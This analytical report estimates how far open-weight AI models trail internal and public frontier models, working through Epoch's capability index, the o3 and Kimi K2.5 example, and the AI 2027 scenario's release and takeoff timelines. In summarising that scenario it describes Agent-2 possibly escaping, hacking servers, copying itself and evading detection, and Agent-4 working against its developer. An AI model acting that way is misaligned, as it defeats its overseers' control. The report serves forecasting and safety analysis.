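# How far open-weight AI models lag behind the best internal and the best public models

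## Internal, public and open-weight frontiers, and the lags between them

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model and run their own copy of it. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has many billions of them. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. Outsiders can use many closed models through a website or a programming interface, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, but some are only ever available inside the company.

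The most capable open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones. The length of that lag matters to people who have to prepare for AI misuse, because once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, anyone can get it and the developer can't take it back. The lag also matters for competition between countries, since most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies.

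Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best public models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. AI companies also run internal models that outsiders cannot use, and some of these are better than any public model. The lag behind the best model in existence is therefore at least as long as the lag behind the best public model, but it is hard to say how much longer because outsiders mostly can't test internal models.

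### Open and closed models

A model can be open-weight while its training data and training code stay secret, so many people avoid calling such models open-source. On its research page *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI treats open-weight releases as one type of open model, and its database sorts them by licence into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial. All three count for the question of who has a capability, because a licence does little to stop someone who has the files and is willing to break its terms.

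A single company can release both open-weight and closed models. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and two days later it released GPT-5 as a closed model. GPT-5 was much better, scoring 150.00 against 140.79 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The Chinese company Alibaba likewise publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models and keeps others closed. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones therefore differs from the lag of Chinese companies behind American ones, though the two overlap a lot in practice.

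The main practical difference is whether the developer can fully withdraw a model after release. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025 and has since removed it from ChatGPT and marked it for retirement in the API (OpenAI, 2025). If Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, stopped hosting that model, people who had downloaded it would still have it.

### From training to public release

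A closed model usually goes through a few stages before the public sees it. First the company trains it. It's somewhat unclear when the model first exists, because developers save and test intermediate versions, and a model may have several more rounds of training after the first long one.

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, write that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, while staff use them, test their safety, measure their abilities and refine them. A company may also hold back a model that can do the work of a software engineer or researcher because it would rather use the model than sell it to rivals. Google's engineers, for instance, have an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. Delaney and Acharya think the incentive to keep models internal will grow as models get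 better at research, and that some important systems may never be released.

Many models then go through a restricted release, in which selected partners, testers or governments get access and the general public does not. OpenAI's o3 is one example. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024, billing the day as an "o3 preview & call for safety researchers". Fortune (2024) reported that only safety researchers could apply for access at that point and that OpenAI had not confirmed a public release date. Applicants had until 10 January 2025 and, according to VentureBeat, had to choose between o3 and the smaller o3-mini and explain how they planned to use it. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* described the programme as an addition to the company's internal testing, its outside testers and the work of the American and British AI safety institutes. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024),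 researchers could use the models only for safety research and could not share their access, and OpenAI could read their prompts and the models' answers.

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Subscribers to three paid ChatGPT plans got it that day, as did developers using the API, although some had to verify their organisation first. Business and university customers on other plans waited another week. Free users got only a smaller model, o4-mini. We therefore count a model as "public" if an ordinary person can sign up and pay for it; free access isn't required.

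These stages give two frontiers. The *internal frontier* on a given date is the highest capability of any model that exists inside an AI company, released or not. The *public frontier* is the highest capability of any model that the general public can use on that date. A model in restricted release counts towards the internal frontier only. This was true of o3 from December 2024 to April 2025, when outsiders had tested it and published scores but ordinary customers could not use it. "Internal" is a slightly awkward word for a model that outside researchers are already trying out. But the comparison is with open-weight models, which everyone can have, so a closed model counts as public only once everyone can use it.

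Open-weight models are public, so they count towards the public frontier. If the best public model were open-weight, the lag between the open-weight and public frontiers would be zero.

### How the two lags fit together

Take some level of capability and call it *c*. It could be a score on a benchmark or the ability to do some particular job. Three dates matter:

- *I(c)*, when the internal frontier first reached *c*;
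- *P(c)*, when the public frontier first reached *c*;
- *O(c)*, when an open-weight model first reached *c*.

The *total lag* is the time from the first date to the last, *O(c)* − *I(c)*. The *public lag* is *O(c)* − *P(c)*, and this is what published estimates measure. The remaining piece, *P(c)* − *I(c)*, is the *release delay*, the time between a capability first existing inside a company and the public first being able to use it. Then

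*O(c)* − *I(c)* = [*O(c)* − *P(c)*] + [*P(c)* − *I(c)*],

or, in words, total lag equals public lag plus release delay.

This is just subtraction, and it holds for any level that an open-weight model has reached. The split is useful because the two parts require different evidence. Anyone can estimate the public lag from benchmark results and release dates. The release delay depends on the date of an event inside a company, and companies seldom publish such dates.

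The release delay for *c* is at least as long as the time for which the developer of the first public model to reach *c* held that model before release. It is longer if another company reached *c* earlier and kept its model private. Suppose that company A reaches *c* in January and does not release its model, while company B reaches *c* in March and releases its model in April. B held its model for one month, but the release delay is three months, because the capability had existed since January.

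### An example: o3 and Kimi K2.5

Epoch gives o3 an ECI of 147.27, higher than any model the public could use before then, so o3 set the public frontier when it was released on 16 April 2025. The first open-weight model with a higher score appears to be Kimi K2.5 (148.22), which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026. That makes the public lag 286 days, or about 9.4 months. If the internal frontier reached o3's level on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, the release delay was 117 days (3.8 months) and the total lag was about 13.2 months.

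No open-weight model with an ECI matched o3 earlier. The closest were Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, at 145.81 in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.46 on 1 December 2025. However, some open-weight models of the period have no ECI, including V3.2-Speciale, a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 released the same day. If Speciale reached o3's level, both lags are almost two months shorter.

A bigger problem is that the uncertainty in the scores is larger than the differences between them. Epoch AI's interval for o3 (144.19 to 154.26) overlaps almost completely with its interval for Kimi K2.5 (145.05 to 154.59). Epoch therefore refits the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those samples. This rule gives an average lag of four months, while requiring a strictly higher score would give six. Qwen3-235B-Thinking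 was only 1.5 points below o3 and may well pass the 5% test, in which case the public lag behind o3 was 3.3 months and the total lag 7.1.

Even with the scores at face value, the lag depends heavily on which level one picks:

| ECI level | Public frontier reached it | Open-weight model reached it | Public lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 145.81 (score of Qwen3-235B-Thinking) | 16 April 2025, o3 | 25 July 2025, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.3 months |
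| 147.27 (score of o3) | 16 April 2025, o3 | 27 January 2026, Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| 148.22 (score of Kimi K2.5) | 7 August 2025, GPT-5 | 27 January 2026, Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 months |

The jump between the first two rows comes from a difference of 1.5 points. Open-weight models got close to o3 quickly, then stayed just under it for half a year. By the time one passed it, the public frontier had moved to GPT-5 and beyond. Because frontiers rise in steps, a lag measured at the top of a step is longer than one measured slightly below it. The 9.4 months is therefore correct for o3's exact score but a poor guide to the usual public lag. An average over many dates, such as Epoch's, is better.

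The 3.8-month estimate of release delay is also unreliable because the model OpenAI announced in December was not the one it released in April. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested both on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the December version scored 75.7% within a fixed limit on computing cost, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On high, it left too many puzzles unanswered for a fair score.

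ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI confirmed between the released o3 and the December version. The released o3 was a different underlying model, and customers could not give it as much computation per question as the December version had used. It accepted images, whereas the December version handled only text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released one directly on the puzzles.

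The score of 147.27 is for the April model, and the December version has no ECI of its own. If the December version was at least as capable overall, OpenAI had reached that level by 20 December 2024, and the total lag is at least 13.2 months, since the model must have existed for some time before the company showed it. If the December version was weaker outside puzzles and mathematics, OpenAI may not have reached 147.27 until early 2025, and the total lag is between 9.4 and 13.2 months, unless another company got there first. The ARC scores are only weak evidence for the first possibility, because they come from a single benchmark that OpenAI had trained the December version for, and the higher score took far more computation than a customer would normally pay for.

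The date of public release is also uncertain. On 2 February 2025 OpenAI opened a research assistant called deep research to subscribers of its most expensive plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on a version of the upcoming o3 optimised for web browsing and data analysis. If this counts as the public arrival of o3's abilities, the release delay is 1.4 months and the public lag is 11.8. April seems the better choice, since nobody could use o3 for general purposes until then, but reasonable people could differ. One advantage of the total lag as a measure is that it is 13.2 months with either date, because changing the release date only moves time between its two parts.

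### The release delay in the sum is an old one

The release delay in the identity is always that of the older model whose level the open-weight model has just matched. In the example, Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, but its total lag includes the release delay for o3, from the winter of 2024–25. What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did with their newer models during the rest of 2025 does not affect the sum.

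A new habit of withholding models therefore takes a long time to appear in the total lag. Suppose companies have been holding models for four months before release, and open-weight models match each public model six months after its release, so the total lag is ten months. Now suppose every leading company decides to hold any model it finishes from January 2026 onwards for a full year. An open-weight model released in the summer of 2026 matches a level the companies reached in the autumn of 2025, under the old habit, so its total lag is still ten months. The same is true of every open-weight model until about November 2026. For most of a year, a historical series of total lags would look steady while the companies' private lead over the public was growing. Finding out about current withholding requires looking at what companies are doing with their models now.

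### Months and points, looking back and looking forward

The lag is how far open-weight models trail closed models in time, and the *capability gap* is the difference in their capability on a single date. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch found an average lag of four months and an average capability gap of 8 ECI points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the frontier starts to move faster, the same four months will cover more points, so the capability gap can grow while the lag stays the same. A claim that open-weight models are "catching up" can therefore be true of the lag but not of the capability gap.

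The lags so far have all been backward-looking, measuring how old the frontier is that open-weight models match today. A forward-looking lag measures how long open-weight models will take to match today's frontier. In late April 2026 the best open-weight model with an ECI was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.60. The public frontier had first passed that score on 18 November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the backward-looking lag was five months when Kimi K2.6 was released on 20 April. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.35. The forward-looking lag from that release is the time it would take an open-weight model to reach that score.

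The five-month figure doesn't settle how long open-weight models will take to match GPT-5.5 Pro's score, because that depends on how fast they improve. Kimi K2.6 was 7.75 points short. Moonshot had gained 3.4 points in the 2.7 months between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, and at that pace closing the gap would take a little over six months. But the best open-weight score had risen by only 5.8 points in the nearly nine months since Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and at that pace it would take about a year. Both estimates are reasonable extrapolations from the same scores, but neither is a reliable forecast.

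Once an open-weight model matches a given frontier, the wait becomes the backward-looking lag for that level. The forward-looking and backward-looking lags are therefore equal if the lag stays constant over time, and reading "four months behind" as "four months from now" assumes that it will. For judging how long society has to prepare, the most important question is when anyone will be able to download what the companies have internally today. That is a forward-looking lag behind the internal frontier, but the best data are on the backward-looking lag behind the public frontier.

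## What AI 2027 says about released, unreleased and open-weight models

How far the internal frontier gets ahead of the public one depends on what companies decide to do with their best models. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes those decisions month by month in a fictional history that runs from mid-2025 to about 2030 and was meant as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI employee, developed the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published it online on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

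The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends for 2025 and 2026. From 2027 onwards, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and its authors think events could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. In November 2025 they added a note to the web version to clear up a misunderstanding about when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. The note explains that 2027 had been their single most likely date, but their median dates were somewhat later.

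AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, and the scenario places the others 3–9 months behind it. DeepCent is the leading Chinese developer.

### The story by date

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025 is Agent-0. The company has just finished training Agent-1, though it keeps updating the model, and is using it internally. Agent-1 is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 several rival public models match or exceed Agent-0, including one with open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late in 2026, just as competitors seem to be catching up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1.

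In AI 2027, OpenBrain first withholds a big model from the public in January 2027. The model, Agent-2, is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. Chinese spies steal its weights in February, which gives DeepCent a model that the public still doesn't have. In March, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3, which is better at coding than any human. By May, OpenBrain has released neither model and has no near-term plans to do so.

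In July other American companies release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a smaller and weaker version of Agent-3. In September it has Agent-4, which it uses only internally and a single copy of which is better at AI research than any human. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about signs that the model is working against the company.

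The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether a joint committee of company and government representatives votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 in either ending. In the "race" ending, it builds Agent-5 in November 2027, gives powerful officials access in December, and has released it to the public by mid-2028. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts Agent-4 down and develops a series of safer models. The fourth, Safer-4, arrives in April 2028, and a smaller version is released to the public in May.

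| Date in the story | Best internal model | Best public model | Best open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Agent-0 | Not stated |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, with further updates | Agent-1 | An unnamed model at least equal to Agent-0 |
| Late 2026 | Latest version of Agent-1 | Agent-1 or Agent-1-mini | Not stated |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 or Agent-1-mini | Not stated |
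| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 or Agent-1-mini | Not stated |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | Not stated |
| September and October 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | Not stated |

Some of the entries for public models are inferences, because AI 2027 doesn't describe every release. In a footnote, it expects OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months but leaves out the incremental ones for brevity. A real company on this path might therefore have released a better model than Agent-1 by early 2027. Its rivals might have too, since AI 2027 doesn't describe their public models between early 2026 and July 2027.

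The size of the gap in early 2026 is also unclear. AI 2027 says in a note that a gap between OpenBrain's internal and public capabilities is beginning to open in that period, but this is also when the company releases its best model. This most likely means that customers get one version of Agent-1 while staff use newer ones. Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by 50% in early 2026, and by January 2027 the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of that research. AI 2027 doesn't make clear whether customers ever get that version.

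### Why OpenBrain withholds models and why it releases them

OpenBrain's official reason for withholding Agent-2 is that the model is dangerous. Its safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision, and says OpenBrain in fact wants to focus on internal AI research. A footnote gives two other, more mundane reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 a lot, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product yet. Companies also often take a few months to get from an internal result to a release, partly because of safety testing.

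How long a model stays unreleased would depend on which of these reasons applies. Routine testing takes a few months. A real worry about danger should last until someone fixes the problem, while the wish to use a model for research has no obvious end.

In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini even though preliminary results from outside evaluators, who received it only a week earlier, suggest that it is extremely dangerous. After one evaluator trains it further on publicly available data about biological weapons, it seems very effective at guiding amateurs through the design of one. The release suggests that danger was not the main reason OpenBrain withheld a model in January. The difference since then is that other companies have nearly caught up.

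In AI 2027, competition prompts all three of the releases described for 2026 and 2027. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 once rivals have matched Agent-0, Agent-1-mini when they seem to be catching up, and Agent-3-mini in response to their new models and their lobbying for regulation. Competition also limits how long the public has to wait for a capability. If the nearest rival reaches OpenBrain's level six months later and releases its model at once, the public gets that capability after six months even if OpenBrain releases nothing. If the rival holds its model back for another three months, the limit is nine months. The limit also rises if OpenBrain's lead grows, and it disappears if no rivals are left. That nearly happens in the slowdown ending, where the President uses emergency powers in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of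 their computing power to OpenBrain. The government still lets the public have a small version of Safer-4 the following May, but by then no American competitor is pressuring it to.

Agent-3-mini also marks a change in what OpenBrain is willing to release. In early 2026 customers got Agent-1 itself, but in July 2027 they get only a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate Agent-3. The best public model is therefore weaker than the best internal one even on the day of its release. AI 2027 says in a footnote that OpenBrain designed Agent-3-mini to need little compute so that serving customers would not slow down its internal work.

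Two weeks after the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by Kokotajlo, gave further motives for secrecy, including hiding that a model exists rather than just not selling it. Company leaders would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up, and they might also fear that someone would shut the project down.

### Who knows about the unreleased models

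In January 2027 only a small group knows what Agent-2 can fully do. AI 2027 counts 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 US government officials. Of the 200 at OpenBrain, 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend). Several Chinese spies also know. In February OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, mainly to stay on good terms with the executive branch.

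In AI 2027, America's allies aren't told about OpenBrain's internal models. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment to mean external deployment only. Since it uses Agent-2 and Agent-3 only inside the company, it never has to share them with the institute. The European Union is similarly behind, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. If a testing agreement only requires a company to share models it is about to release, outside testers see those models only shortly before the public does.

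In August the White House gives its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, some information about Agent-3 and limited access to it. By September that model is out of date too, and after the October leak the allies are furious to learn they have seen only obsolete models. The leak makes Agent-4's existence public, but nobody outside gets to use it. So the public can learn about the best internal models without getting access to them any sooner.

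### The release delays that follow

Kokotajlo and colleagues never give a release delay as a number. One can work it out from their dates, level by level.

| Level of capability | First exists internally | First public model at least as good | Implied release delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1, first version | Late 2025 | Agent-1, early 2026 | About 3 months |
| Agent-2, as of January 2027 | January 2027 | Agent-3-mini, July 2027 | About 6 months |
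| Agent-3, as of March 2027 | March 2027 | Probably none by October 2027 | Probably more than 7 months |
| Agent-4, as of September 2027 | September 2027 | Small Safer-4, May 2028, or Agent-5, by mid-2028 | About 8 or 9 months |

The first figure is the least precise. It runs from the middle of the last quarter of 2025 to the middle of the first quarter of 2026, but the true interval could be anything from a few days to six months. The six months for Agent-2 is firmer because both dates are specific. It assumes that Agent-3-mini is better than Agent-2 was in January. AI 2027 doesn't quite say this, but it does say that Agent-3-mini is far better than the rival models of July, which were already approaching Agent-2's January level.

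The delay for Agent-3 depends on how much weaker the mini version is. The mini is less capable than Agent-3, but Agent-3 had been improving since March, so the July mini could conceivably match the March original, which would make the delay only four months. The Agent-4 row depends on the two endings, which are the most speculative part of the scenario. It also assumes that a small Safer-4 is at least as good as Agent-4, which seems likely because Safer-2 already roughly equals Agent-4 in January 2028.

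The delays grow from about three months to eight or nine. AI 2027 assumes that companies will increasingly prefer using their models to selling them. The longer delays follow from that assumption, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

Outside the scenario, in the essay on secret AGI, Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability about 3–9 months after it first exists. He predicted that leaders would try to keep AGI secret for longer. The 3–9 month range fits most of the table, but it measures the time to announcement, and the delay before release could be somewhat longer. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 almost four months before the public could use it. Kokotajlo also said the essay had been in his drafts for a year, so his guess may describe the companies of 2024 as much as those of 2025.

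### What is missing about open-weight models

AI 2027 mentions only one open-weight model, an unnamed one that has caught up with Agent-0 by early 2026. It doesn't say who developed the model or what its successors can do. The term "open source" comes up once more, in the slowdown ending, as something activists talk about.

AI 2027 doesn't give enough dates to calculate the total lag at any level of capability. For Agent-0, it gives a date for the open-weight model but not for when Agent-0 first existed inside OpenBrain. For Agent-1 and every later model, it gives internal and public dates but no open-weight date. Even the public lag behind Agent-0 is uncertain, because the scenario doesn't give the date OpenBrain released Agent-0. The footnote about release cadence might mean that Agent-0 came out about eight months before Agent-1, which would make the public lag at most about eight months,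 but it could equally refer to the interval between Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini.

AI 2027 does state a lag for DeepCent, which in mid-2026 is about six months behind the best OpenBrain models. A footnote compares this with DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 was competitive with OpenAI's o1, which the footnote dates to December 2024. The footnote argues that the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and presumably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before o1 launched. R1 was open-weight, so adding the one-month public lag to the release delay of "a few" months gives a total lag of perhaps four to six months for a real open-weight model, although the release delay rests on a presumption about what OpenAI had internally.

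If DeepCent published the weights of its best models, the scenario's total open-weight lag would be DeepCent's six months plus however long it held the models first. Romeo Dean's background paper for the project, *Security Forecast* (2025), gives some support for using six months as the total. Dean puts China about six months behind the US internal frontier until early 2027 and describes the Chinese frontier of 2025 as open source. He argues that China has little reason to give up openness until its own research is good enough to help the Americans.

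But DeepCent never publishes a model in the scenario, and the government starts to nationalise Chinese AI research in mid-2026. Dean's argument about openness is also mostly about research ideas, and he expects China to become much more secretive once it has stolen Agent-2. From then on, DeepCent's lag is a poor estimate of the open-weight lag. By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain because of the theft and its spies, but this doesn't give the public a better model to download.

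A long LessWrong post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI*, criticises this omission. The post slightly overstates its case by claiming that the scenario doesn't mention open models at all, but its main objection, that the scenario leaves out the models whose risks are hardest to contain, is fair. The scenario's own account of Agent-3-mini supports this objection. The model is safe enough for the public only because it runs on OpenBrain's servers and is very hard to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training). The government in the story believes that if terrorists got the weights, there would be a significant chance of the model destroying civilisation. AI 2027 gives no date for when an open-weight model will be that good.

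In a reply in the comments, Kokotajlo came closer than any other AI 2027 author to estimating the total lag. He thought that maybe some minor lab would release an open-weight equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, which would be a total lag of 11 to 22 months. In the story, the public gets a model at least as good as the February one in July 2027, so about five of those months are release delay and the other 6 to 17 are public lag. He stressed that he wasn't confident and that such a release was not at all guaranteed, given its obvious risks and everything else that would be going on.

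So the lag Kokotajlo had in mind for 2028 was probably at least twice as long as DeepCent's six months in 2026. This is a guess from a comment thread, not part of the published forecast. When the critic asked why the scenario left all this out, Kokotajlo answered that space was very limited and the subject hadn't seemed worth including, because AI research would be moving so fast by 2028 that a year-old model would hardly matter.

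## Why a constant lag could leave open models further behind

Kokotajlo's view that a year-old model would hardly matter by 2028 depends on how much AI would improve in that year. His co-author Scott Alexander set out the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post of personal opinions that the rest of the team doesn't necessarily share. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Open-source AI trails the leading companies by a year or two, and this lag will stay about the same.
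2. The intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until it far surpasses humans, takes only a year or two.
3. So when the leading AIs pass human level, open-source AIs will be only somewhat better than the best AIs of 2025.
4. AIs that far behind can't restrain a superintelligence.
5. Therefore open-source AIs won't be an effective check on the superintelligences that come out of the explosion.

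Alexander's conclusion depends on the fourth step, though he doesn't state it separately. The conclusion is also narrower than his heading for the passage, "The (ir)relevance of open-source AI", because a model that is useless against a superintelligence could still help someone design a virus.

The argument conflates three questions: whether the lag is long, whether progress accelerates, and whether being behind makes open models irrelevant. One can be true without the others. For example, if open models stay two years behind and progress is steady, the capability gap doesn't widen.

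Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if AI capabilities grow exponentially, the ratio between the leader and a follower that stays a fixed time behind remains the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases even though the time lag doesn't change.

### The arithmetic

AI 2027 describes the acceleration with an AI R&D progress multiplier. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines this as how much faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without any AI from after 2024. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish.

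Better algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. With a multiplier of *m*, overall progress therefore runs at about

(1 + *m*) / 2

times its normal speed. For a multiplier of 10 this gives 5.5, which Kokotajlo and colleagues round to about 5.

The table applies the formula to the twelve months ending in August 2027, holding each multiplier fixed until the scenario gives the next one. An "ordinary month" is the amount of progress that would take a month without AI help.

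| Period | Multiplier | Overall speed | Calendar months | Ordinary months of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September–December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| January–February 2027 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| March–May 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| June–July 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 11 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Total | | | 12 | 41.5 |

So the year contains about 41 months of ordinary progress, almost a third of it in August. This illustration uses a fictional company's numbers and is not an estimate for any real company. The total also depends quite heavily on the steps in the table. If the multiplier instead rises smoothly between the same values and reaches the scenario's 50 at the start of September, the total is about 59 months.

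If a follower's lag is constant, the capability gap is the progress the leader made during that lag. The next table compares the same lag in two different years. It assumes that AI did not speed up progress before 2026 and sped it up by a factor of 1.5 from January to August 2026, based on the scenario's figure for early that year.

| Constant lag | Gap at the end of August 2026, in ordinary months | Gap at the end of August 2027, in ordinary months |
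| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 2.5 | 18.5 |
| 4 months | 5 | 26.5 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 31.5 |
| 12 months | 14 | 41.5 |
| 24 months | 26 | 55.5 |

A model 12 months behind goes from 14 ordinary months behind to 41.5, though nothing has happened to its lag.

The table also shows that Alexander's argument depends less than one might expect on its first premise, a lag of a "year or two". A lag of about a year was a common estimate when AI 2027 came out, but Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months, well short of Alexander's figure, at least for public models. By the end of August 2027, a four-month lag still amounts to 26.5 ordinary months of progress, nearly two-thirds of the gap that a full year would give, because so much of the progress comes at the end.

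The premise may still be about right for internal models. If the release delay grew to the eight or nine months that AI 2027 implies for Agent-4, open models four months behind the best public models would be about a year behind the best internal ones.

### What followers need to keep a constant lag

Assuming a constant lag is rather generous to open-weight developers, because it means they repeat the leader's entire acceleration after a delay. If the best open-weight model is 12 months behind at the end of August 2027 and still 12 months behind a year later, its developers have made 41.5 ordinary months of progress in those 12 calendar months.

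If a follower's best model matches the one the leader had a year earlier, it is as good a research assistant as the leader had then. With similar computing power, the follower should therefore get about the same multiplier as the leader did then. DeepCent fits this pattern in August 2027, when it is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June.

But DeepCent has only about half of OpenBrain's computing power, and new American export restrictions make chips harder to get. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore think DeepCent's lag is more likely to grow than shrink. If its multiplier stayed at 10 after August, DeepCent would need 3.4 months to match the progress OpenBrain made in July and August, so a two-month lag would grow to 3.4 months.

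The outlook is much worse for a follower that lacks the models causing the speed-up. An open-weight developer that is 12 months behind at the end of August 2027 and progresses at the ordinary pace from then on would need 41.5 months, until early 2031, to reach the leader's August 2027 level. With a constant multiplier of 2, which the latest Agent-1 provides, it would need almost 28 months. To keep the lag at 12 months, it would need a steady multiplier of about 6.

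These figures probably overstate how much work followers have to do. Followers can read published research, train their models on the outputs of better ones, and skip ideas that have already failed elsewhere. They can also use the leaders' public models, which may be better than any open-weight model, as research assistants. All of these advantages depend on how much the leaders reveal or release.

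Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on going faster. The longer release delay would increase the total lag in two ways, since the public would wait longer for each capability and open-weight developers would have worse tools for reproducing it. The public lag might not reflect either effect, because the public frontier would be stalling too.

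Alexander thinks fear of AI hacking could also slow down open models. He expects AI to become frighteningly good at hacking before biology, and thinks this would pressure companies like Meta and DeepSeek to stop releasing models until they were sure nobody could jailbreak them for cyberattacks. Companies may be unable to guarantee that for a model whose weights anyone can retrain.

A leader might also use its advantage to take resources from followers. Lifland makes this point in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He considers a two-month lead very wide during a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb from automated research to superintelligence. Chips would be worth far more to the company with the better AI, so it might be able to buy them from companies with worse AI. The lag would then grow because those companies would have fewer chips to catch up with.

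### How fast the explosion would be

The multipliers for 2027 are the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody has observed an AI that far surpasses human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the takeoff by splitting it into steps and guessing how long each would take human researchers with no AI help and a fixed supply of computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up each step.

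They start from a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply. They give a 15% chance that this system would already be a superhuman AI researcher. If it isn't, their median estimate is that getting there would take four years of human-only work. A multiplier rising from 5 to 25 along the way would shorten that to about 0.3 years.

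The later steps would take much longer with human work alone. The median estimate is 19 years to get from a superhuman researcher to one vastly better than any human (80% interval: 2.3 to 380 years), and another 95 years to reach superintelligence in every field (80% interval: 2.4 to a million years). The multipliers reach 250 and then 2,000, so more than a century of human work fits into about one calendar year.

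If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, about a year later. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In December 2025 the page gained a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

In the interview, published in August 2026, Lifland gave a median estimate of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years. When the leaders finish, open models with a one-year lag would be halfway through a two-year takeoff but nine years into a ten-year one. In the ten-year case, Alexander's third step is false.

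Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, doubts that this kind of explosion will happen. He expects AI to stay roughly on the trend measured by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. He also expects several companies to keep training and releasing models at a fast pace. Each company would then have a long series of models with smaller differences between them, rather than a few big jumps like the one from Agent-3 to Agent-4.

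Frequent releases by several companies would keep release delays short and give open-weight developers a steady supply of good public models to work with. Barak agrees with the AI 2027 team that the opposite case, with no competition and only internal deployment, is risky.

Lifland has moved some way towards this view of competition and now thinks a close race is more likely. AI 2027 has a single leader partly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and changing that later would have meant rewriting the whole story. A close race would probably make the gap between internal and public models smaller than in the scenario, where it is often at least a few months.

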